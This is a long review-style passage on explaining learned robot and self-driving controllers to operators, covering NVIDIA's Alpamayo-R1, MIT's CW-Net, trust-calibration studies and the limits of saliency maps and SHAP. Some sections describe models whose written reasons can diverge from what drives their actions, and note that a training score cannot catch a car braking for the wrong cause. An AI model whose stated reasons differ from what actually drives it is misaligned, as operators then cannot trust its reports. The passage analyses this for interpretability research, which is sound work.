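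This counterfactual is a tested fact about the controller, and it helps the operator predict what the robot will do. But one action can have several counterfactuals. If the robot slows only when a person is near and the floor changes colour, then "it would have kept its speed on a plain floor" is also true. There is no natural way to decide whether an 80 cm change in the person's distance is smaller than a change in floor colour, so the program's designer has to choose a measure. As a result, the operator may never be told that the floor affects the robot's speed.

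A robot's controller runs in a closed loop, so a counterfactual that keeps the robot from slowing at one step might only delay the slowing by a tenth of a second. The program that generates the counterfactual should therefore also simulate what happens next. An edited image may also look unlike anything the camera would record. Each counterfactual applies to only one scene, although some newer methods can prove that an explanation holds across a range of inputs.

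### Teaching the operator with wrong answers

These methods all give operators information but leave them to make sense of it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses two classroom techniques to help them do so. In self-explanation, learners put their reasoning into words. With erroneous examples, they see a wrong answer, explain the mistake and correct it.

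Participants learned how two simulated robots moved around small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package. It lost one point for every move and extra points for driving through mud, and participants had to work out the mud penalty from demonstrations. Suppose the direct route takes four moves and crosses mud, while a detour takes six moves and avoids it. If *m* is the mud penalty, the taxi loses 4 + *m* points on the direct route and 6 on the detour. A taxi that loses as few points as possible would take the detour only if *m* is at least 2. It would drive through the mud instead of taking an eight-move detour only if *m* is at most 4. Each demonstration rules out some values, and a learner who has narrowed *m* down enough can predict the taxi's route on a new grid.

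After some demonstrations, participants took short tests in one of three forms. One group predicted the robot's path, and another also explained their reasoning. The third group saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Narayan chose the incorrect paths from common mistakes in an earlier study, such as believing that crossing mud carries a smaller penalty than two moves. Anyone who answered wrongly saw their own path next to the correct one.

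Of the 39 participants, 30 came back a day or so later for a second test. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either in the first test (p = 0.528) or the second (p = 0.873), and they gave similar ratings of how taxing the task was. Between the two tests, average scores rose a little in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that did not. This difference was not significant (p = 0.590), and the groups in the second test had only 8 to 12 people, but Narayan presents it in the abstract as a finding that the techniques improve retention. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

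Most participants who wrote explanations reasoned about costs and rewards, for instance that a detour was not worth it, and they generally did better than those who said they were copying the demonstrations or just restated the goal. This may be because such reasoning works, or because people who already understand the robot can explain it in these terms. The approach also suits this task unusually well, because the taxi's behaviour follows exactly from a few costs, while a robot arm trained by imitation has no short list of costs for the operator to discover.

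### When the robot names what it is unsure of

Sometimes the most useful thing to know about a controller is what its training left out. Suppose a person repeatedly guides a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table, always keeping the mug upright but passing a laptop at very different distances. The demonstrations alone don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think about it.

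Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use variation across demonstrations to find features that the demonstrator may have neglected. Their program measures how much each feature, such as tilt or distance to the laptop, varies. A spread of 40 cm might be normal for one feature and large for another, so the program compares the result with simulations in which the demonstrator either did or did not attend to that feature. It then picks the set of features that were most probably neglected and puts them into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person gives more demonstrations with that in mind, and the learning algorithm gives these new demonstrations more weight for the named feature.

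Twelve people tried this with a real arm, each teaching it under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature it was unsure of. The arm's learned reward improved by 0.021 after the explanation, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching. These changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths, but the difference between the explanation and the other conditions was significant.

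Most of that advantage seems to come from the weighting. When the researchers weighted the demonstrations the same way in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation made the learned reward worse by 0.017. The advantage therefore does not show that the explanation led people to give better demonstrations, although it is reasonable for the algorithm to use the fact that the person has just heard which feature to concentrate on. The named feature was also always the right one, because the researchers set it themselves. They tested the detection step only in simulation.

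The participants' own reports are more relevant to operators. After hearing the explanation, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature. After watching the arm's flawed plan, they often picked the wrong feature, even though they knew all four goals of the task. So watching a robot perform badly may not be enough for an operator to work out what it failed to learn. Still, only five of the twelve participants preferred the explanation, while another five preferred watching the plan, partly because it gave them a concrete path to correct.

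### Written reasons from vision-language-action models

Some vision-language-action models write out reasons before they act, which seems to offer the operator an explanation at no extra effort. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1, for example, takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input. It writes a short passage about what the car should do and why, then plans a path for the next six seconds (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo-R1*, 2025).

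The model learns to write these passages from 700,000 labelled video segments. When the recorded car slows for a vehicle ahead, for example, the labelling process selects the moment half a second before the car starts to slow. An annotator looks at the two seconds before that moment and lists what could have influenced the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lane, and writes a sentence connecting the two. The sentence cannot cite later events as causes, which is a sensible rule because earlier datasets sometimes gave reasons that the driver could not have seen yet. People check roughly 10 per cent of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

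These sentences are an annotator's account of why someone else's car moved as it did. The controller's own workings play no part in them. It learns to produce the text that an annotator would write about a scene and to drive as the recorded car drove. The training objective for this stage maximises log π(text, action | scene), which is equal to

log π(text | scene) + log π(action | scene, text).

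This sum does not require the action to depend on the text. If the scene alone is enough to predict the action, the network can ignore the text and do equally well on the right-hand term. The decision in the text probably does help the network, because the annotator chose "change lane to the left" after seeing the car do it, and the images available to the network may not be enough to predict that move. The reason in the text, such as a parked van ahead, helps less because it comes from images the network already has.

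*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained this way can cite things that aren't in the scene and can write one thing while planning another. NVIDIA therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same scene and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score has three parts:

- A separate reasoning model compares the text with the annotated text and grades it from 0 to 5.
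- A program checks whether the text and the planned path agree.
- The path scores better if it is smooth, close to the recorded path and free of collisions.

To check whether the path agrees with the text, the program translates the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It then extracts the intended behaviour from the text and compares it with those movements using fixed rules. The score is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. The table uses invented cases to show how this would work for a model that has written "slow down for the pedestrian and stay in lane".

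| Planned path | What made the model slow down | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Slows, goes straight | The pedestrian | 1 |
| Slows, goes straight | A shadow on the road | 1 |
| Keeps its speed | (it didn't slow down) | 0 |

The score can detect when a model's text describes slowing down but the model doesn't slow the car. It can't detect when the model slows the car for the wrong reason, which matters to a safety driver because a car that brakes for shadows may not brake for a pedestrian in full sun. The reasoning model's grade can't detect this either, because it is higher for text that names a real cause for slowing down in that scene, even if the network is responding to a shadow.

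According to the paper, reinforcement learning improved agreement between text and action by 37 per cent and the reasoning grade by 45 per cent. The training rewarded both qualities, so improvement was to be expected. The preliminary study by Foutter and colleagues showed that such training doesn't always improve the reasoning.

NVIDIA's strongest evidence for the reasoning text is that it improves driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths differed from the path the car actually took by an average of 0.868 m for a model trained with reasoning text and 0.994 m for one trained on paths alone. This suggests that learning to write about causes teaches the network something useful. But this training could improve the network's weights even if the network doesn't use the text while driving, so the result doesn't show that a particular sentence affected a particular turn of the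 wheel.

The model's design allows either possibility. A separate network produces the final path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this network uses everything the language model has processed: the images, the car's motion, the instructions and the reasoning text. Information about the pedestrian can therefore travel from the images to the path without passing through the words. A controller that computed its speed only from the written words "person, 0.8 m" would have no such route.

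Researchers can test whether a model uses its text by changing the words and leaving the images alone. Changing the words had a very small effect on the robot arm in one of the two DeepThinkVLA experiments described in the first section and a large effect in the other, so an operator can't assume that every sentence influences the action.

Changing the reason while keeping the decision would be a particularly useful test for an operator. An experimenter could replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "stop for the red light" in a scene that contains both. If the model uses its stated reason, the car should now stop at the line, wherever the pedestrian is. If the car's path stays the same, perhaps only the word "stop" is affecting it. Foutter and colleagues' "turn right" standard concerns only the decision.

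Even a clear result needs careful interpretation, because the text and images describe the same scene during the imitation stage. Text that contradicts the images therefore puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, where it may behave unusually. Text can also correctly name the cause of an action without causing the action itself. Suppose an experimenter removes the pedestrian from the images and lets the model write new text. If the sentence about the pedestrian and the braking both disappear, the pedestrian caused both, and the explanation was faithful even if the words had no influence on the brakes. Researchers therefore need to edit the images as well as the text to find out whether explanations are faithful.

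A safety driver would in any case struggle to read the text in time to use it. One passage in NVIDIA's paper, generated as the car approaches a stop sign, is 42 words long. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, it takes about ten seconds to read, but the planned path covers only the next six seconds.

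## Do explanations make operators' trust more accurate?

A safety driver has no time to read a 42-word passage but might have time for three words and a number. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built a display that shows short phrases such as "close to cyclist", each with a probability, while the car drives. The display uses a concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), which Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) first described in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026.

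CW-Net provides some of the best evidence so far that explaining a learned controller can correct an operator's beliefs about a real vehicle. In other experiments, explanations raised trust in wrong answers as well as right ones, or made skilled people perform worse. Much seems to depend on whether the operator can check the explanation and still has time to act on it.

### Putting named concepts inside the planner

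A self-driving car's planner decides what path to take. In Motional's experimental planner, a neural network turns information about the surroundings into a long list of numbers, and a final stage uses them to score possible paths. The numbers aren't labeled, so a person who reads them learns nothing.

CW-Net inserts a concept classifier just before the final stage. This network takes the unnamed numbers as input and estimates how likely each phrase on a list is to apply to the scene. It was trained on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The final stage must then use these estimates to score the paths.

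The displayed probability determines what the car does, unlike a caption from a separate program. A toy example with one concept and invented numbers shows how. Suppose the display shows *p*, the estimated probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", and the final stage gives braking a score of 1 and keeping speed a score of 5 − 10*p*. The car then brakes whenever *p* is above 0.4. If the display reads 0.9, keeping speed scores −4 and the car brakes. If it reads 0.1, keeping speed scores 4 and the car keeps its speed.

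The researchers also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding it would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, puts the difference in driving capability at less than 1 per cent in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. However, CW-Net could make the same decisions for different reasons, so an engineer debugging the original planner has to assume that CW-Net copied its reasons too. This assumption is plausible because the classifier reads the original planner's internal numbers.

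In a second version, the classifier runs in parallel with the planner and its estimates don't affect the path. This version's explanations are post-hoc.

### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The team tested CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. In the first of three tests, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone for no obvious reason, and the display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle". According to *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the driver then repositioned the car relative to the parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on.

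This test used the parallel version, so the design did not guarantee that the phrase named the real cause. The driver's manoeuvre provided some evidence that closeness to parked cars had made the planner stop, because the planner continued once the car moved away from them. Moving the car also changes the planner's other inputs, so one successful manoeuvre is not conclusive, but it gave the driver a practical way to get the car moving.

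In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display had been showing a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data, which led the planner to "hallucinate" a stopped vehicle at that spot.

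Removing the cone was enough to refute the driver's theory without CW-Net, but the display gave the team a better theory to test next. Without it, they could have kept removing objects from the track one at a time and never found the cause, because the supposed vehicle was not there to remove.

The third test is the most important for safety because the car appeared to behave correctly. It stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably concluded that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the display showed very little activity for the cyclist concept, so the driver became more cautious around the cyclist before anyone knew what was wrong. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have caused a collision, and a separate backup system had overridden them and braked.

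Accounts of this fault differ. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. Drawing on the paper, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reconciles the two accounts by explaining that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to use information about cyclists.

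Although the car stopped every time, whether the driver's original trust was accurate depends on how much protection the cyclist had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working planner and the backup system each miss one cyclist in 100, independently of each other. Together they would miss one in 10,000. If the planner ignores cyclists, the car misses one in 100, which is a hundred times the risk. The display gave the driver evidence of this extra risk. Watching the car would hardly reveal it, because a car that misses one cyclist in 100 will still stop safely 20 times in a row about 82 per cent of the time.

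However, a low value for the cyclist concept could mean either that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the classifier was bad at recognising cyclists. The driver could not have known which, but extra caution was sensible in either case. Centrum.cz reports that the classifier detected bicycles less well. The two problems may be connected, because a classifier that reads the planner's internal numbers can't find a cyclist there if the planner never received information about one.

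### How far to believe the display

In the MIT News article, Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful", meaning that the concepts it shows determine what the car does. The version in which the decision passes through the concepts has a much better claim to this description than models that write out their reasoning usually have. A driver can still be misled in two ways.

One is that the phrase may be false as a description of the road. The phantom stopped vehicle is an example, and The Rundown notes that the paper's supplementary results show classification errors. Even a classifier with good overall accuracy can be wrong most of the times that it reports something rare. Suppose that a car really is approaching a stopped vehicle in 50 moments out of 1,000. A classifier that detects 40 of these, and also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other 950 moments, has these results:

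| | Display reports a stopped vehicle | Display doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No stopped vehicle | 95 | 855 | 950 |

In this invented example, the display is right in 895 of 1,000 moments, or 89.5 per cent. But when it reports a stopped vehicle, it is right only 40 times out of 135, or about 30 per cent. The same problem affects any detector of rare events.

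A false alarm means different things in the two versions of CW-Net. In the version where the decision passes through the concepts, a false "approaching stopped vehicle" pushes the car to brake, so the driver should take it as a warning that the car may brake even when the road is clear. In the parallel version, the same false alarm might be only the classifier's mistake and have no effect on the car. A driver who doesn't know which version is running can't tell how to use the display.

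The other problem is that a concept's value may carry more information than its name suggests. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists this problem, called concept leakage, among the known weaknesses of networks that decide through named concepts. For instance, the value for "close to cyclist" might be 0.02 on an empty road and 0.04 on an empty road with a bus lane. The final stage could learn to steer differently at 0.04. The driver would read both values as "no cyclist" and not know that the bus lane was affecting the steering through this value.

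Leakage could also explain why a planner can lose so little performance when it has to decide through named concepts. But the concepts may simply cover nearly everything the planner needs, and the small performance difference doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers can test for leakage by changing something in the scene that no phrase mentions, such as the bus lane, and checking whether the path changes while the display appears to stay the same.

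Sinha and Zhang also list entangled representations, in which the network doesn't keep its concepts separate. If "close to another vehicle" always rises together with "approaching stopped vehicle", a driver can't tell from the display which of them is making the car brake. The survey covers concept-based models in general, so it identifies faults to test for in CW-Net but doesn't show that CW-Net has them.

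### From one driver to larger groups

A test with one safety driver on a track can show that an explanation can correct a mistake, but not how often it will, so Kenny and colleagues also ran studies online. The study in the 2024 preprint measured how far 120 participants agreed with the safety driver's mistaken explanation of the car's behaviour. This directly tests whether an explanation removes a particular false belief, but it does not measure trust, and participants could reject the driver's theory without finding the correct one.

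The Rundown describes two studies for the *Nature* paper. One was an online study of nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other was a study of situational awareness that analysed 99 people after attention checks. The second study compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a better comparison than no information because any extra display might make people pay more attention. The researchers reported that concept explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events.

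The result for surprising events matters more, because people can already predict much of what a car does in ordinary traffic. But a person was driving the car during the public-road recordings used in the 99-person study, and the participants were at their computers and could not brake. The study is therefore evidence about how well people predict the car's behavior, and it is unknown whether CW-Net leads to earlier takeovers or fewer crashes.

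The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tried in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. They also say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. Several of the researchers work for Motional, and they declare a patent application for the technology in the paper.

The choice of planner probably made the display look more useful than it would be in a finished product. Tomov says the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", so there were faults for an explanation to reveal. With a planner that rarely fails, the phrases would match the driver's expectations for hours at a time, and the driver could easily stop looking at them and miss the one time the cyclist value stayed low.

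### Changing trust without changing the robot

The display was useful in the cyclist test because it made the driver more cautious, but many researchers test which explanation produces the most trust. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a model of forces, learned from human demonstrations, with a grammar of the steps in the task. Participants watched it with different kinds of explanation, and real-time displays of its internal decisions produced more trust than a written summary. The explanations that produced the most trust did not necessarily come from the components that contributed most to the robot's performance.

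The robot was equally good at opening bottles whichever explanation people saw, so if one group trusted it more than another, they cannot both have trusted it exactly the right amount. The experiment shows that explanations can change trust considerably, but not which group's trust was most accurate. An engineer who picked the highest-rated explanation based only on trust ratings could hide the component that operators most needed to know about.

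Wrong explanations can lower trust in the same way. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives based on common crash situations, such as a vehicle ahead braking suddenly or an object falling from it at night. Errors in some of the car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with its explanations. People also rated its driving lower, even though the driving was identical.

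Whether that drop in trust is irrational depends on where the explanation comes from. If the car's decision depends on the explanation, an error in it is evidence of a fault in the driving. If a separate program writes the explanation afterwards, an error may reveal only a fault in that program. Passengers rarely know which kind they have, so the same drop in trust could be accurate in one car and mistaken in another.

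Explanations can also make people rely more on a system's answers whether they are right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both the correct and the incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

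An effect like this can look like progress if researchers count only correct decisions. The operator in the second section relied on the robot arm in 90 per cent of its 160 good picks and 35 per cent of its 40 bad ones, and so made 170 correct decisions. If an explanation added five percentage points to both rates, the operator would let 152 good picks go ahead and stop 24 bad ones, making 176 correct decisions, but the number of errors let through would rise from 14 to 16. The explanation would be worth having if those errors were dropped parts, but not if they were injuries.

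The experiment with language models involved no robots and no time pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The effect of inconsistencies is more encouraging for robotics because it resembles the result of the cyclist test. In both cases, people became more careful when part of an explanation did not fit, as when the display barely registered a cyclist the driver could see.

### When checking an explanation is worth the effort

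The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to if people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Their overreliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake.

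A highlighted path through a difficult maze is a good explanation in this sense, because tracing it is much quicker than solving the maze. A turn-by-turn written description of the same path might be just as accurate but save no effort. Vasconcelos and her co-authors suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make checking easy enough. This would also fit the results of the food-photograph experiment described in the second section.

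*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) presents one of the more positive results for robots. In an online simulation, a robot scouted buildings and reported whether they were safe. A human teammate then had to decide whether to take the time to put on protective gear before going in. Automatically generated explanations improved trust, people's understanding of the robot and the team's performance, and the outcomes varied with the content of the explanations.

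That task suits explanations well because the robot finishes its scan before the person decides, and the person has one clear choice to make. An explanation that includes the robot's confidence or its sensor readings is directly relevant to that choice. A safety driver, by contrast, has to read the display while watching the road and being ready to brake.

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja et al., 2021), participants worked with a software robot to build a house in the video game Minecraft. Explanations of the robot's behaviour made people more aware of what was going on, which helped novices perform better, though too much information could also overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations than without. The researchers conclude that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanation than they gained from the extra information.

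This is a problem for anyone who wants to show explanations to safety drivers, who are experts by training. It doesn't contradict the CW-Net result, because the expert builders could presumably already work well with their partner, while the safety driver had a false belief that affected safety. But it suggests that a display can be useful during a week of testing and a nuisance after that. Once the driver knows that the planner ignores cyclists, seeing a low value whenever a cyclist appears adds little, unless engineers have changed the planner.

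### Learning about a failure before it happens

The CW-Net driver had another advantage over most operators because the car repeated its mistakes. It kept stopping at the same place, so the driver could form a theory on one approach and test it on the next, and did not need the display to help within a second or two.

The same explanation can give a driver more time to act if it comes before the drive. In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 10 m/s towards a cyclist 40 m ahead, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 25 m to stop, 15 m while the driver reacts and 10 m while braking. That leaves 15 m, or 1.5 seconds, for the driver to look at the display, notice that the cyclist value is low and decide to take over. A driver who learned about the fault the day before can approach at 5 m/s instead. The car then needs only 10 m to stop, which leaves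 30 m, or six seconds, for the decision.

Drivers could also learn about a controller before they rely on it. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) tested AutoPreview, a system that lets people see what an autopilot would do before they switch to it. Ten people watched three-minute videos of simulated driving, five with AutoPreview and five watching the autopilot directly. They then predicted when the autopilot would change lanes. The average timing error was 0.67 with AutoPreview and 1.09 without it.

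The paper reports this difference as significant, with a *t* statistic of 2.69, but its own averages and standard deviations (0.27 and 0.35) give about 2.1, below the 2.31 that a standard two-sided test requires with groups this small. The autopilot also used model-predictive control, which chooses actions by calculating their likely consequences from an explicit model, rather than a learned controller, and the only behaviour of interest was when it changed lanes. A learned planner with an unsuspected blind spot for cyclists is harder to preview, because the driver would need to see it meet a cyclist with the backup system switched off or its interventions clearly marked.

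## Why can explanations not show that a controller is safe?

Explanations cannot show that a controller is safe because they concern particular situations, while a safety property covers every permitted state. An explanation can also be wrong about what caused an action. Even when it is right, the action may be dangerous, a series of actions that each look harmless may end in a collision, or the operator may not have time to read the explanation.

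### A fault in one state out of a thousand

Suppose the mobile robot from the first section has a fault. In 0.1 per cent of states it commands 1.8 m/s with a person 1.0 m ahead, although it needs 1.17 m to stop from that speed. An engineer draws 200 states at random and gets a perfectly faithful explanation of the robot's action in each. Any one draw misses the fault with probability 0.999, so all 200 miss it with probability

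0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The engineer therefore has an 82 per cent chance of getting 200 true explanations, none of which involves the fault. The engineer would need about 3,000 states to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, or about 3 million if it affected one state in a million.

The explanations do not improve these odds. An engineer who recorded only the robot's speed in the same 200 states would be just as likely to find the fault. Explanations help only if they suggest which other states to examine. The critical states of Huang and colleagues are a better choice than random ones, but they leave out states whose danger the controller has not learned.

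Some explanations try to describe the whole controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers many methods that train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate an opaque one. A tree that matches the robot's controller in 99.9 per cent of states could still be wrong about the states where the robot drives at people. An engineer could then prove that the tree is safe without learning what the controller does in those states. A few newer explanations hold across whole regions of states, but only because they come with a proof.

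### Computing heatmaps and feature scores

The calculation so far assumed that every explanation was faithful. How realistic this is depends on the explanation method. The most common methods score each part of the input.

The simplest saliency map is a gradient, ∂S/∂x, where *S* is the controller's output, such as a speed, and *x* is the image. For each pixel, it measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map can be badly wrong when small changes to the image no longer affect the output. Suppose a network computes a "person" score *p* between 0 and 1, and commands a speed of 1 − 2*p* m/s, or zero once *p* passes 0.5. At *p* = 0.8, the speed is zero and stays zero if *p* changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, so the map shows the person as having no influence, although the person is the only reason the robot stopped.

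The integrated gradients method deals with this by starting from a baseline input, such as a blank image, and averaging the gradient along the path from there to the real image. If the baseline has *p* = 0, the gradient is −2 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 for the rest, an average of −1.25. Multiplying this average by the total change in *p*, 0.8, gives −1, which is correct because the person lowered the speed by 1 m/s. But with a baseline of *p* = 0.6, the result would be zero again.

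Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, don't need access to the network's internals. LIME hides random parts of the input, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a weighted sum of the parts to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages that change over all possible orders.

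For example, suppose a robot brakes at 1.2 m/s² if it detects either a person or a change in floor colour, and at 2 m/s² if it is also carrying a load. All three features are present. If they are added in the order person, floor, load, the person adds 1.2, the floor adds nothing and the load adds 0.8. If the order is load, person, floor, the person adds 2. Over all six orders, the person and the floor average 0.73 each and the load 0.53, which add up to 2. These scores are correct by SHAP's definition, but the operator can't tell from them that the change in floor colour alone would have made the robot brake.

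### Testing whether the scores reflect the controller

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the minimal requirement that an explanation of a network should change when the network does. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The maps from gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when no learned weights remained. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and found that Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

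Integrated gradients had a more confusing result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after much of the network had been randomised, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer had changed completely. People who judged the maps by eye would probably have missed this. An ordinary edge detector produces similar pictures without using the network at all, so a heatmap that outlines a pedestrian may show only the edges in the image. Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since the map can depend on the network's weights and still point to the wrong cause.

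Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about such agents that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three had further experimental support. They then tested some similar claims by changing the game.

In Breakout, players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball. A saliency map highlights the area around a gap in the wall, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. But the saliency depended heavily on where the gap was. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, it faded in one direction and grew in the other. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it to zero, the agent played worse by differing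 amounts, but the saliency on the score barely changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent's play. A supervisor needs that information to predict a robot's behaviour.

A basic reason these problems persist, as Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, is that nobody has independent knowledge of why a deep network produces its output, so nobody can tell when a plausible, confident heatmap is wrong. As a remedy, they built a version of the Atari console in which every operation is known and gradient methods also work. They have shown that checking explanations against it is feasible, but they haven't yet run a full comparison of methods.

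Robotics researchers differ in what they conclude from such pictures. Many vision-language-action models have attention weights, which record how strongly the network draws on each patch of the image. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps in which these weights concentrate on grippers and target objects as a demonstration of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise", but *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) describes its heatmaps as a qualitative diagnostic and not a causal attribution. The second reading is safer because, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied Interpretability*, attention shows where a model focuses but doesn't establish that the action depended on what was there. Demonstrating immunity to distractors would require running the robot with distractors added.

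Newer methods are better, but none works everywhere. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested a fast approximation for finding which internal parts of a model affect its actions. The approximation closely tracked the slower direct test in the robot model GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so engineers can't assume that a method checked on one model will work on another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a neural network with what happened when researchers altered those features. The scores were moderately correlated with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) but had no significant correlation with its direction, which in a robot could mean whether it slows down or speeds up near a person.

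### When tests of faithfulness disagree

It is also unclear what a test of faithfulness should measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks how far the output falls. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features instead. These two can conflict, as with the robot that brakes at 2 m/s² for a person, a floor change and a load.

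| Explanation | Braking with only this feature | Braking without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| "A person was ahead" | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| "It was carrying a load" | 0 | 1.2 |

The person is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because the person alone keeps more of the braking, but the load is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing the person changes nothing while the floor colour is still there. Both measures are valid. An operator should use sufficiency to learn whether the robot will brake for a person on a plain floor, and comprehensiveness to learn whether the person made any difference this time. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the setting has to justify the choice of measure.

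Some measures are also too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one measure checks only whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which some methods guarantee by construction. With so many methods, settings and measures to choose from, a developer can make a post-hoc explanation look sound when the model is not.

### A true explanation of a dangerous action

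Suppose all these problems were solved, and the robot's explanation is "it drove at 1.8 m/s because the gap was larger than 0.9 m". This is faithful, since the controller has learned to slow down only when the gap is below 0.9 m. But the rule it describes is unsafe, because the robot needs 1.17 m to stop. A person has to compare the explanation with the stopping distance to notice this, and the stopping distance depends on the brakes and isn't in the explanation.

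Critics of explanations in medical AI often say that explaining an output is different from justifying it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, agree and add that this is true of explanations in general. A controller that is interpretable by design can therefore have the same fault, but an engineer can find it by reading the 0.9 m rule directly, without waiting for a state that reveals it.

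### Where a series of actions leads

Collisions can also result from actions that look harmless one at a time. Imagine that the robot is driving down an aisle, past a person standing half a metre to the right of its path. It drifts 1 cm to the right in one step. The new camera view is slightly less like the training data, so the next error is 10 per cent larger, and so on. After *n* steps the total drift is

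0.1 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) metres,

which passes half a metre at step 19. At ten steps a second, that takes less than two seconds. An explanation of the first action could be entirely accurate and reveal an error of only 1 cm, which hardly anyone would think worth fixing.

Many explanation methods leave this effect out. Zhang and colleagues' method blurs random regions of the image and measures how much the robot's next action changes. They score each step along a recorded expert path so that diverging paths don't distort the measurement. This is a sensible way to find out what the controller responds to now, but it can't show where the response will take the robot.

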